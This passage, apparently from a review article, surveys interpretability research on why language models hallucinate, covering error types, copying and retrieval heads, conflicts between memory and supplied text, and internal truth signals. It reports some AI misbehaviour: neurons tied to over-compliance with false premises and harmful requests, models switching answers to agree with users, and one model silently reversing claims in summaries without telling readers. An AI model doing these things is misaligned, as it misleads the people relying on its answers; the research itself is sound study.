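The paper gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct. It may use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. By contrast, if a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" simply because Portland is a plausible city.

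The first example contains a mistake, because Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Using "taught" instead would correct it. The mistake shows how easily a strong association can lead to a wrong answer.

The experiments themselves did not ask about cities. Cheang and colleagues asked for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in the database Wikidata, with 12,293 prompts in all. They tested two open base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, always taking the most probable token, and sorted the answers into three classes:

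- **Factual associations** are correct answers.
- **Associated hallucinations** are false answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject.
- **Unassociated hallucinations** are false answers that depend on it only weakly. "Detached errors" is a convenient shorter name.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking, and $m$ is their average, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

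$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{m(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. A false answer was classed as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and as detached otherwise. This threshold is fairly strict, so some errors classed as detached may still depend moderately on the subject.

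LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 detached errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. Mistral's proportions were similar.

The mix changed greatly with the popularity of the subject, which the researchers estimated from monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. These are the results for LLaMA:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Detached errors |
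|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors may be a substantial part of the hallucinations people see in practice, because people often ask about popular subjects. That is plausible, but even in the most popular group of subjects, detached errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

### Detecting the two kinds of error

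The researchers then tested whether various signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. Some signals came from probes trained on LLaMA's activations, while others used only the output or the subject's popularity. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Signal | Associated errors | Detached errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
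| Attention from the last position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of five repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All six signals detected detached errors fairly well, but the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject detected associated errors no better than chance. A model may be as confident when it names the wrong father for a famous person as when it names the right one.

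Refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of error and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. The model then refused 82% of new questions of the same kind when trained on detached errors, but only 33% when trained on associated errors.

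The model trained on detached errors also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse a question that led to an associated error than one it could answer.

Some of the evidence for the split between associated and detached errors follows from how Cheang and colleagues made it. They sorted errors by how much blocking attention to the subject mattered, so, as expected, attention to the subject was stronger in associated errors. They acknowledge this and offer two other interventions as independent checks, one that corrupts the subject's vectors and one that corrupts the vector at the last position. The first is only partly independent, because if an answer depends on information that attention carries from the subject, corrupting the subject's vectors should also change the answer.

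The popularity figures are better evidence because the sorting does not use Wikipedia page views. The length of the subject's vector is also a useful check, because the model computes this vector without the attention that the researchers blocked. Vectors for associated errors were about as long as those for correct answers, but vectors for detached errors were about 5% shorter in the middle layers.

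The definition does not guarantee the two most important results either, that associated errors were hard to detect and that attempts to train refusals for them failed. Sorting made associated errors resemble correct answers only in that both depend on the subject. The activations could still have contained a strong signal of truth that separated the two.

### Whether true and false answers have different causes

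Detached errors, which made up 84% of LLaMA's errors in this test, came from a different computation than true answers did. The subject had less influence, and the model spread its probability over many possible answers. Researchers could detect this difference from the activations without knowing the right answer. Scott Logic's description of true and false answers as "causally indistinguishable" is therefore wrong for detached errors.

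For associated errors, Scott Logic is much closer to the truth. The same components matter as in correct recall, and most signals barely distinguish these errors from correct answers. But an AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the activations differ somewhat. The probe may have detected something other than truth. For example, if associated errors were more common for spouses than for birth dates, a probe could have beaten chance just by detecting which of the two a prompt asked about.

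The causes of right and wrong answers can also differ even when the steps are the same. In the Obama example, the model answers "Chicago" because training created a strong link between Obama and Chicago, and the model failed to select a birthplace from its associations. With different training text, the same steps could have produced "Honolulu", just as the water thermometer works the same way whether it is right or wrong.

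These experiments show that the way a model recalls facts helps explain its usual accuracy. When a model has learned the relevant fact, early layers retrieve associations with the subject and later layers select among them. The selected answer is usually right if the training text linked the right object to that subject clearly and often enough. Nothing in this process checks the answer, so recall does not safeguard against false ones.

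The evidence for the split comes from two fairly small models that completed short sentences without writing out any reasoning, and many of the people in the prompts were obscure. The proportions could be very different for a current assistant answering everyday questions.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can also give a false answer to a question that it has just answered correctly several times. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right every time. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the models knew about 66% of the answers by this test, got about 30% wrong every time, and got fewer than 4% right only some of the time.

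The researchers then changed the prompt for questions the models had answered correctly. Some prompts imitated an insecure user or contained spelling mistakes, but others only asked for accuracy. Depending on the model, dataset and prompt, between 3.7% and 14% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first answered correctly that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear. When the prompt asked for answers that were "truthful and meticulously accurate", its answer was the Arctic fox.

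The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not have caused the change. In either case, the model had not lost the fact. Kim and colleagues had found that rewording could correct many errors, and these results show that it can also cause them.

Simhi and colleagues checked their test of knowledge by steering the models away from typical wrong answers and towards typical correct ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should help more when the model already contains the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the test classified as known, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on the others. Most errors in both groups remained.

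Between 9% and 43% of errors on known answers came with high certainty, so checking for low confidence would miss them. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found that models reproduce some confident errors across different settings, which suggests that these errors are systematic. Simhi and colleagues also found that two models usually failed on different questions, even among those that both could answer.

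One possible explanation is that a model associates both the polar bear and the Arctic fox with Greenland, and a small change in the prompt alters which one it selects. That would fit the findings of Niwa and colleagues, though their experiments concerned years rather than instructions.

Simhi and colleagues' results were also more encouraging than Cheang and colleagues'. A probe trained under one kind of prompt to detect errors on questions whose answers the model knows worked almost as well under other kinds, so these errors appear to have something in common inside the model. The two studies may disagree because they selected different errors. If a model has the right answer available, the competition between that answer and the wrong one might be detectable in its activations. An associated error may involve no such competition, because the wrong answer could be the model's only strong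 association.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual parts of a model that are more active when it hallucinates. They studied neurons, the units in an MLP layer that each respond to one learned pattern. For a trivia question, they sampled ten answers, and collected 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model was producing the answer:

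$$\text{contribution of neuron } j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the vector that the layer adds, $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$, and the double bars mean length. A classifier that penalises the use of many neurons then selected a small set that could predict hallucinations. In the six models tested, it selected between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

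In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected neurons correctly predicted whether an answer to a trivia question was a hallucination 82.7% of the time. The same number of random neurons did so 68.4% of the time, so other neurons also carry information about errors. The selected neurons usually worked on new types of question too, including questions about things that do not exist. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, their accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43.1%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

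Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests, though the trend was not smooth in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give people what they ask for even at the expense of truth or safety, and do not store false facts.

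The same neurons also predicted hallucinations in the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed most of them relatively little, so they seem to arise in pretraining. A base model has not been trained to please users, so "over-compliance" is an odd description of what the neurons do in it. They might make the model continue a text the way its opening suggests, for example by supplying an answer after any question.

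Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma. They could again predict hallucinations from a few neurons. In Gemma, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on questions from web searches.

The particular neurons mattered less than the original results suggested. Of the 22 neurons the classifier selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it had not selected. Resampling the training data often changed which neurons it selected, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. The classifier seems to pick somewhat arbitrarily from larger groups of neurons that behave alike.

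Switching off the selected neurons in Gemma reduced accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues consider this a small but real causal effect. But if the selected neurons caused hallucinations, one might expect accuracy to rise without them.

Two features of the experiment make the drop hard to interpret. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so replacing a false answer with "I don't know" would not have improved the score. They also selected every neuron that the classifier used, whereas Gao and colleagues selected only those whose activity predicted hallucination. Some of the neurons that Cavus and colleagues switched off may therefore be more active when the model answers correctly.

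## How a model copies from text it has been given

A model that summarises a contract does not have to remember it, because the text is in the prompt. In such tasks, an answer is accurate if it is faithful to the supplied text. Researchers have found attention heads that copy from the prompt, and disabling these heads makes models hallucinate more. This is evidence against Scott Logic's claim that models have no mechanism for this kind of accuracy either.

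### Repeating a sequence

The simplest known copying mechanism is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes it as an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B, and A appears again, the head makes B more probable.

Suppose a prompt contains an invented surname, Zorvath, which the model splits into two tokens:

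| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mrs | Zor | vath | phoned | . | Mrs |

The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that two heads in different layers work together:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it. The vector at "Zor" then contains the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
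2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was "Mrs". It finds "Zor" and raises that token's logit.

Once the model has produced "Zor", the same steps lead it to "vath". The name does not have to appear in the training text, so the model can copy a name that it could not recall from its weights.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models depend on induction heads when learning to predict artificial token sequences from the prompt alone. Disabling these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a model with 3 billion much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

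Documents often repeat names and phrases, so copying from earlier text lowers a model's prediction error, even though pretraining does not directly reward faithfulness to that text. Some of this copying is done by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the prompt's length.

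### Finding a passage in a long document

A question about a document often uses different words from the passage that answers it, so matching repeated tokens may not be enough. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that retrieve the answer from a long text. They inserted a sentence into thousands of words of unrelated text, then asked a question that only this sentence answered. One such sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

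They counted a head as copying a token if its highest attention weight was on that token in the inserted sentence and the model then produced the same token. The head's score is

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the inserted sentence and $g$ is the set that the head copied. A head that copied nine tokens out of ten would score 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests and called it a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified in the models they examined, which came from four families.

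Disabling the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, brought every model's performance on new tests below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, a sensible suggestion that was not in the text. With only some of them disabled, it mentioned the sandwich but left out the park.

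Wu and colleagues also asked Mistral-7B-Instruct questions about news articles too recent for it to have memorised. Disabling retrieval heads reduced its score by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. The smaller drop suggests that other components also help with ordinary documents. When the model answered exam questions directly from memory, disabling either kind of head made little difference.

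Part of the explanation may be that the set of active heads keeps changing. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B were copying at a typical token, but 238 did so at some point. The researchers ran the model once at each token to find the active heads, disabled them, and ran it again. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of disabled heads rose to 20. The size of the drop is less surprising because they chose heads that were copying that very token. Other heads started copying when these were disabled, but they could not make up for the loss.

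*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score can also miss heads that help a model paraphrase, because it counts only word-for-word copying. Good summaries contain a lot of paraphrase, and much less is known about how models keep paraphrases faithful to the source text than about how they copy it.

Strengthening retrieval heads also seems to help. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal answers to the ones they gave with retrieval heads disabled. On prompts of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for answering with citations from 3.09 to 5.25 out of 100. The same training with other heads disabled raised it only to 3.45. Qwen3-8B gained less, and at that length it did slightly better when the training used randomly chosen heads instead.

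These experiments are the clearest evidence against Scott Logic's claim that no mechanism keeps models faithful to a source. Researchers can identify the heads and describe what they do. Disabling them can make a model hallucinate while its language stays fluent. The heads probably exist only because copying helps prediction, but they help explain why a model usually gets the date right when it summarises a contract.

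Retrieval heads also help explain why a model hallucinates in some cases and not others. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models sometimes hallucinated even when no heads were disabled. When they did, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which contained no useful information. In other errors, the heads were active but copied from the wrong passage.

### When the text contradicts memory

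Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied prompts that make a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then ask about it. They used only questions that the models answered correctly without the false statement. In the later layers, they found "memory heads" that promote "Paris" and "context heads" that promote "Rome". Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share based on the supplied text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

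However, the same head can favour memory in one prompt and context in another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) disabled individual heads in Gemma-2b and ranked them by their effect when the prompt contained a single false sentence. For two of the top four, the effect reversed when a coherent false paragraph replaced the sentence. "Memory head" and "context head" therefore describe what a head does in a particular kind of prompt, not necessarily a fixed role.

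Early MLP layers also matter because they retrieve associations with the subject. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found that a conflicting statement in the prompt can suppress this retrieval. When they blocked attention from the subject's name to the statement, models shifted towards the memorised answer. Restoring the MLP outputs from the unblocked run removed most of that shift, so the statement must have affected the answer largely through those layers.

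The models also accepted images, and identifying a subject from a picture takes more layers than reading its name, which may leave it too late to suppress recall. When a prompt gave the wrong country for a building, Gemma-3-12B answered with the memorised country 2% of the time if the question named the building, and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. Models differ greatly, though. Ministral-3-8B gave the memorised country 89% of the time even when the question named the building.

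A model's certainty also affects whether it follows the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined prompts that draw on both the text and the model's own answer. On these prompts, a Llama model followed the text 84.6% of the time when its memory of the fact was least certain, and 53.8% when it was most certain.

Whether a model uses the text it has been given or its memory can depend more on the prompt's wording than on the model's size. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models and found that larger ones tended to rely more on memory. But in Qwen3-14B, replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence that began "Of course" changed the rate at which the model used its memory by 95 percentage points.

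### Unsupported answers from a good document

This competition can produce a hallucination even when the document is correct and contains the answer. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) compared faithful and hallucinated responses by Llama-2-7B-chat. It measured how closely each response matched the parts of the document that each head attended to, and how much each MLP layer changed the token probabilities.

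For hallucinated responses, the match was lower in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and late MLP layers changed the probabilities more. The heads had often attended to the right passage, but the answer did not include the information from it. Adding noise to the copying heads' attention or amplifying the late MLP layers made faithful responses less probable. The same changes to other components had a smaller effect.

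Sun and colleagues conclude that the late MLP layers add too much parametric knowledge. Their measure is indirect, because an MLP layer can change token probabilities without recalling a fact. But their conclusion fits the other evidence that recall and copying compete.

### How faithful current models are

Supplying text can greatly improve accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test made up of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed to answer without searching the web. With a search tool, the same model answered 60.0% of them correctly. A second attempt without search might have fixed a few of the errors, but probably not most.

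Models still add material that the source text does not support. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, asked models to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the text provided, then used another model to judge which summaries contained hallucinations. In its results from late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3% of summaries, compared with 13.6% for the more capable Gemini 3 Pro.

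These rates are for whole summaries. If each summary contained ten statements that were equally and independently likely to be wrong, a rate of 13.6% would mean that only about 1.5% of statements were unsupported.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rate summaries by human writers and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence, so a summary that reads better may be slightly less reliable.

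*Faithful by Design* (2026) examined three models' summaries of clinical trials. Unsupported claims were the worst of six problems, but the models generally reported statistics correctly. This may be because a model can copy a number token by token, while an explanation for patients requires paraphrase and inference.

A model can copy a quote correctly and still attach it to a claim that the quote does not fully support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured whether word-for-word quotes supported the clinical claims that models attached to them. Of 621 claims by Claude Sonnet 5, the quotes fully supported 239, partly supported 376 and did not support 6. In a typical partly supported claim, the model had added something that the quote did not support.

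### When the document lacks the answer

If someone asks for the renewal date in a contract that does not give one, retrieval heads have no date to copy. But the model's training on other contracts may make some date a more likely answer than "The contract doesn't say".

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering questions and documents that models had handled correctly. For example, it removed a chief executive's name, or gave a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Models had to answer or refuse by selecting a code for the reason they could not answer. With a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused with the right code in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, the best model was DeepSeek-R1, at 47.4%.

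These figures also count a refusal with the wrong code as a failure, so the failures were not necessarily all invented answers. With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused. But it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered, so it did not distinguish well between the two kinds of question.

Missing information was the easiest problem for models to recognise. They did worst when the document contained relevant information at the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asked for a city's average income. The model then has something to copy, but it does not answer the question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the instructions gave them a list of reasons to refuse, which ordinary users rarely do.

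### When the document is false

Copying works the same way whether the supplied text is true or false. In the earlier example, where the text misdates Google's founding, a retrieval head can copy "2001" as easily as it would copy "1998".

Adding detail to a false document can make a model more likely to give the false answer. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The false answer became more probable in all 31 models, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

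When a document makes a false claim, a model sometimes follows what it learned in training instead, and it does not always say so. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models and training versions to summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether their main claim agreed with what the models had learned. Faithfulness was between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points lower when the claim conflicted with what they had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but it often refused to summarise unsafe or socially sensitive claims, and the researchers counted refusals as unfaithful.

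One version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, reversed such claims without telling the reader more often, in 46.9% of its summaries of conflicting documents on these subjects. Such a summary may be factually correct, but it would mislead a researcher collecting examples of medical misinformation.

Memory also helps only when the model has learned something relevant. If a company's unpublished accounts overstate its profits, a model reading them has no other figure to recall, so its retrieval heads will copy the false one.

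## Internal signals of truth and confidence

Neither recall nor copying includes a step that checks whether the answer is true, but a model's activations could still contain a signal that tracks truth. If that signal influenced the answer, it would be part of the mechanism that Scott Logic says does not exist. If Mácha's thesis is right, there is no such signal, because tokens are not true or false by themselves.

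### Probes for truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to find signals of truth inside language models. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and these did better than methods that used only the model's output. Marks and Tegmark then reported that a linear probe was enough, so a single direction in the activations could separate true statements from false ones. In 2025 Orgad and colleagues found that such directions differed greatly between tasks, and that probes often failed on tasks they were not trained on.

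*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler in which truth probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. The activations varied along at least two relevant directions, one of which depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Probes also have trouble when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probe accuracy could fall to chance on familiar facts when judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items.

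Ying and colleagues tested how well probes in Llama-3.3-70B generalize across five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The probes classified statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, so they do not simply detect whether a statement matches the real world.

The same probes were barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting answers the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, though they suggest the general one may be a mixture of specialised ones.

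### How a truth signal could arise without labels

Pretraining text is not labeled as true or false, so a language model would have to develop a truth signal for some other reason. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that such a signal helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat.

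They looked for this pattern in 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because this style of labelling calls an event "false" when the text presents it as not having happened. An accurate report that a bomb did not explode therefore contains a false event. The figures show that denials cluster. The moon-landing example makes it plausible that falsehoods do too, but the figures don't establish this.

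Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers to test whether clustering would be enough to produce a truth signal. Each training sequence had four tokens, made up of two subjects, each followed by its attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", and otherwise both are random, as in "France, Lima, Japan, Oslo". A model that has learned the capitals can predict from "France, Lima" that the last token will probably be random.

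Suppose 80% of the sequences are true. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving "Tokyo" a probability of about 80% and spreading the rest over all the attributes. Its penalty is then 0.22 on every true sequence, where it could have been zero. On every false sequence it is 1.61 higher than it needs to be. The average waste is 0.50. In general, if there are very many possible attributes, a model that infers whether the sequence is true saves

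$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

on the last token. The saving is largest, 0.69, when half the sequences are true. When 99% are true it is only 0.056, but even that was enough for the signal to develop.

### Cancellation and normalisation

The simplest model in the study has one attention head and no MLP layers. At each position, the head averages what the tokens so far contribute. Training gives a subject and its correct attribute opposite contributions, roughly as follows:

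| Token | Contribution |
|---|---|
| France | − "France" + "predict Paris" |
| Paris | + "France" − "predict Paris" |
| Lima | + "Peru" − "predict Lima" |

"France" and "Paris" cancel out, while "France" and "Lima" leave four separate terms. The vector is therefore shorter in a true sequence. If $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ are the sizes of the subject's two terms, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$ are the sizes of the attribute's, and the directions are all perpendicular, the squared lengths of the sums differ by

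$$\lVert \text{false} \rVert^2 - \lVert \text{true} \rVert^2 = 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

With every size equal to 1, the sum has a squared length of 4 for "France, Lima" and 0 for "France, Paris".

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate true from false sequences at this point, because the leftover terms point in a different direction for every false pair. But transformers also rescale their vectors to a standard length, a step called normalisation. Part of each vector, such as the marker for the token's position, is the same in true and false sequences. After rescaling, this shared part is larger when the rest of the vector is smaller.

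If the position marker and the attribute's own vector in the example each have length 1, the head's average adds 1 to the squared length in the false sequence and nothing in the true one, so the total squared lengths are 3 and 2. Rescaling the total vector to length 1 shrinks the position marker to 0.58 in the false sequence and 0.71 in the true one, and a linear probe can detect this difference.

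Rescaling also affects the prediction. After "France, Paris, Japan", it makes the model more likely to predict "Tokyo". After "France, Lima, Japan", nothing has cancelled the signal to predict "Paris", so "Paris" and "Tokyo" score equally.

When Ravfogel and colleagues let training adjust all the weights, including those that set the attention pattern, the model learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false sequences. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident in the correct attribute when the first pair was false. This version never developed the signal when its training included no false sequences. Small transformers with MLP layers, trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were both true or both false, went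 through the same two phases.

### The signal in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about the languages people speak. The model assigned the correct language about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. A linear probe on the middle and later layers separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. Steering the model from "false" towards "true" tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

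Researchers measured how often Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public snapshots from its training, completed a fact correctly, and how well a probe of the model could detect whether the preceding statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

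In Pythia, memorisation and the truth signal grew together, without the sudden change seen in the small model. The probe's accuracy also increased gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation caused this increase. They present their small model as showing one way a truth signal could arise. The signal in Pythia probably arises in other ways, perhaps in addition to this one.

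In this theory, the "true" attribute of a subject is just the one that the training text gives most often. If most documents repeat the same myth, such a signal would mark the myth as true. Krestnikov's models similarly preferred a false rule when it was more common than the correct one.

In the small model, the signal depends on whether "France" and "Paris" belong together, which is a property of the whole statement rather than of either word alone. A network trained only on tokens can therefore develop something closer to a representation of truth than Mácha's thesis allows, although Mácha could fairly say that agreement with common text is not truth.

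The signal exists because it helps the model predict the next token, so it is not a safeguard against falsehoods. After a false statement, better prediction means making the correct answer less likely. If a user begins with several falsehoods, the signal that helps the model detect them may also make it more likely to add further falsehoods.

### How much the signal affects answers

Llama-3-8B responded to steering, so the direction has some influence on its answers. Ying and colleagues found much weaker effects in a Llama model of the same size. They asked it 1,024 factual questions and compared the probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type. Steering along specialised truth directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Where the model had initially preferred the wrong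 answer, steering had almost no effect. The general direction may therefore be useful for monitoring a model but contribute little to its accuracy.

Orgad and colleagues also reported that activations sometimes contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

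Most of that information also reached the model's output. The logit for "YES" was always higher than the logit for "NO", but the gap was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. The size of the gap distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logits.

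These were logic problems, and factual recall might work differently. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models on four multiple-choice tests. They used the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers as a truth direction. On three of the tests, which covered knowledge and reasoning, this direction was less accurate than the model's own output in every model, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. They concluded that on these tests the direction mostly reflects which answer the model has chosen.

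TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, was an exception, because the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41 points. This seems to conflict with the idea that truth is whatever the training text repeats, which would make popular myths look true. However, a direction found from the answers alone, without the questions, did 96% as well. It also worked on separate true and false statements, so Armstrong and colleagues think it detects something true about the answer's content. The wording of myths and corrections might also contribute. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models, because its output had become as accurate as the direction.

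Developers can also use such signals in training. *Features as Rewards*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that using probe readings as rewards reduced hallucinations. The readings then influence what the model learns, though the model may have made little use of that information before.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

A model's confidence could also match how often it is right, without the model having any general representation of truth. Pretraining tends to produce this match, called calibration, for individual tokens. That doesn't guarantee calibration for whole answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens but mean the same thing.

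Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a language model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. They sampled many answers to each question, used another model to group those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the first model's confidence. A calibrated model's most common answer should be right on about 70% of the questions where that share is 70%.

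Nakkiran and colleagues propose that calibration of this kind also comes from the prediction penalty. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, it would predict text better by making all versions of its most likely answer slightly less probable. To do that, it needs information about which answer it is likely to give before it produces the first token, but not about which answer is correct. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. Their explanation also assumes that pretraining finds these improvements, which is plausible.

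The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first, because the answer then depends on reasoning they have not yet produced. Tests on four datasets, with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, supported this: base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Post-training also often damages calibration.

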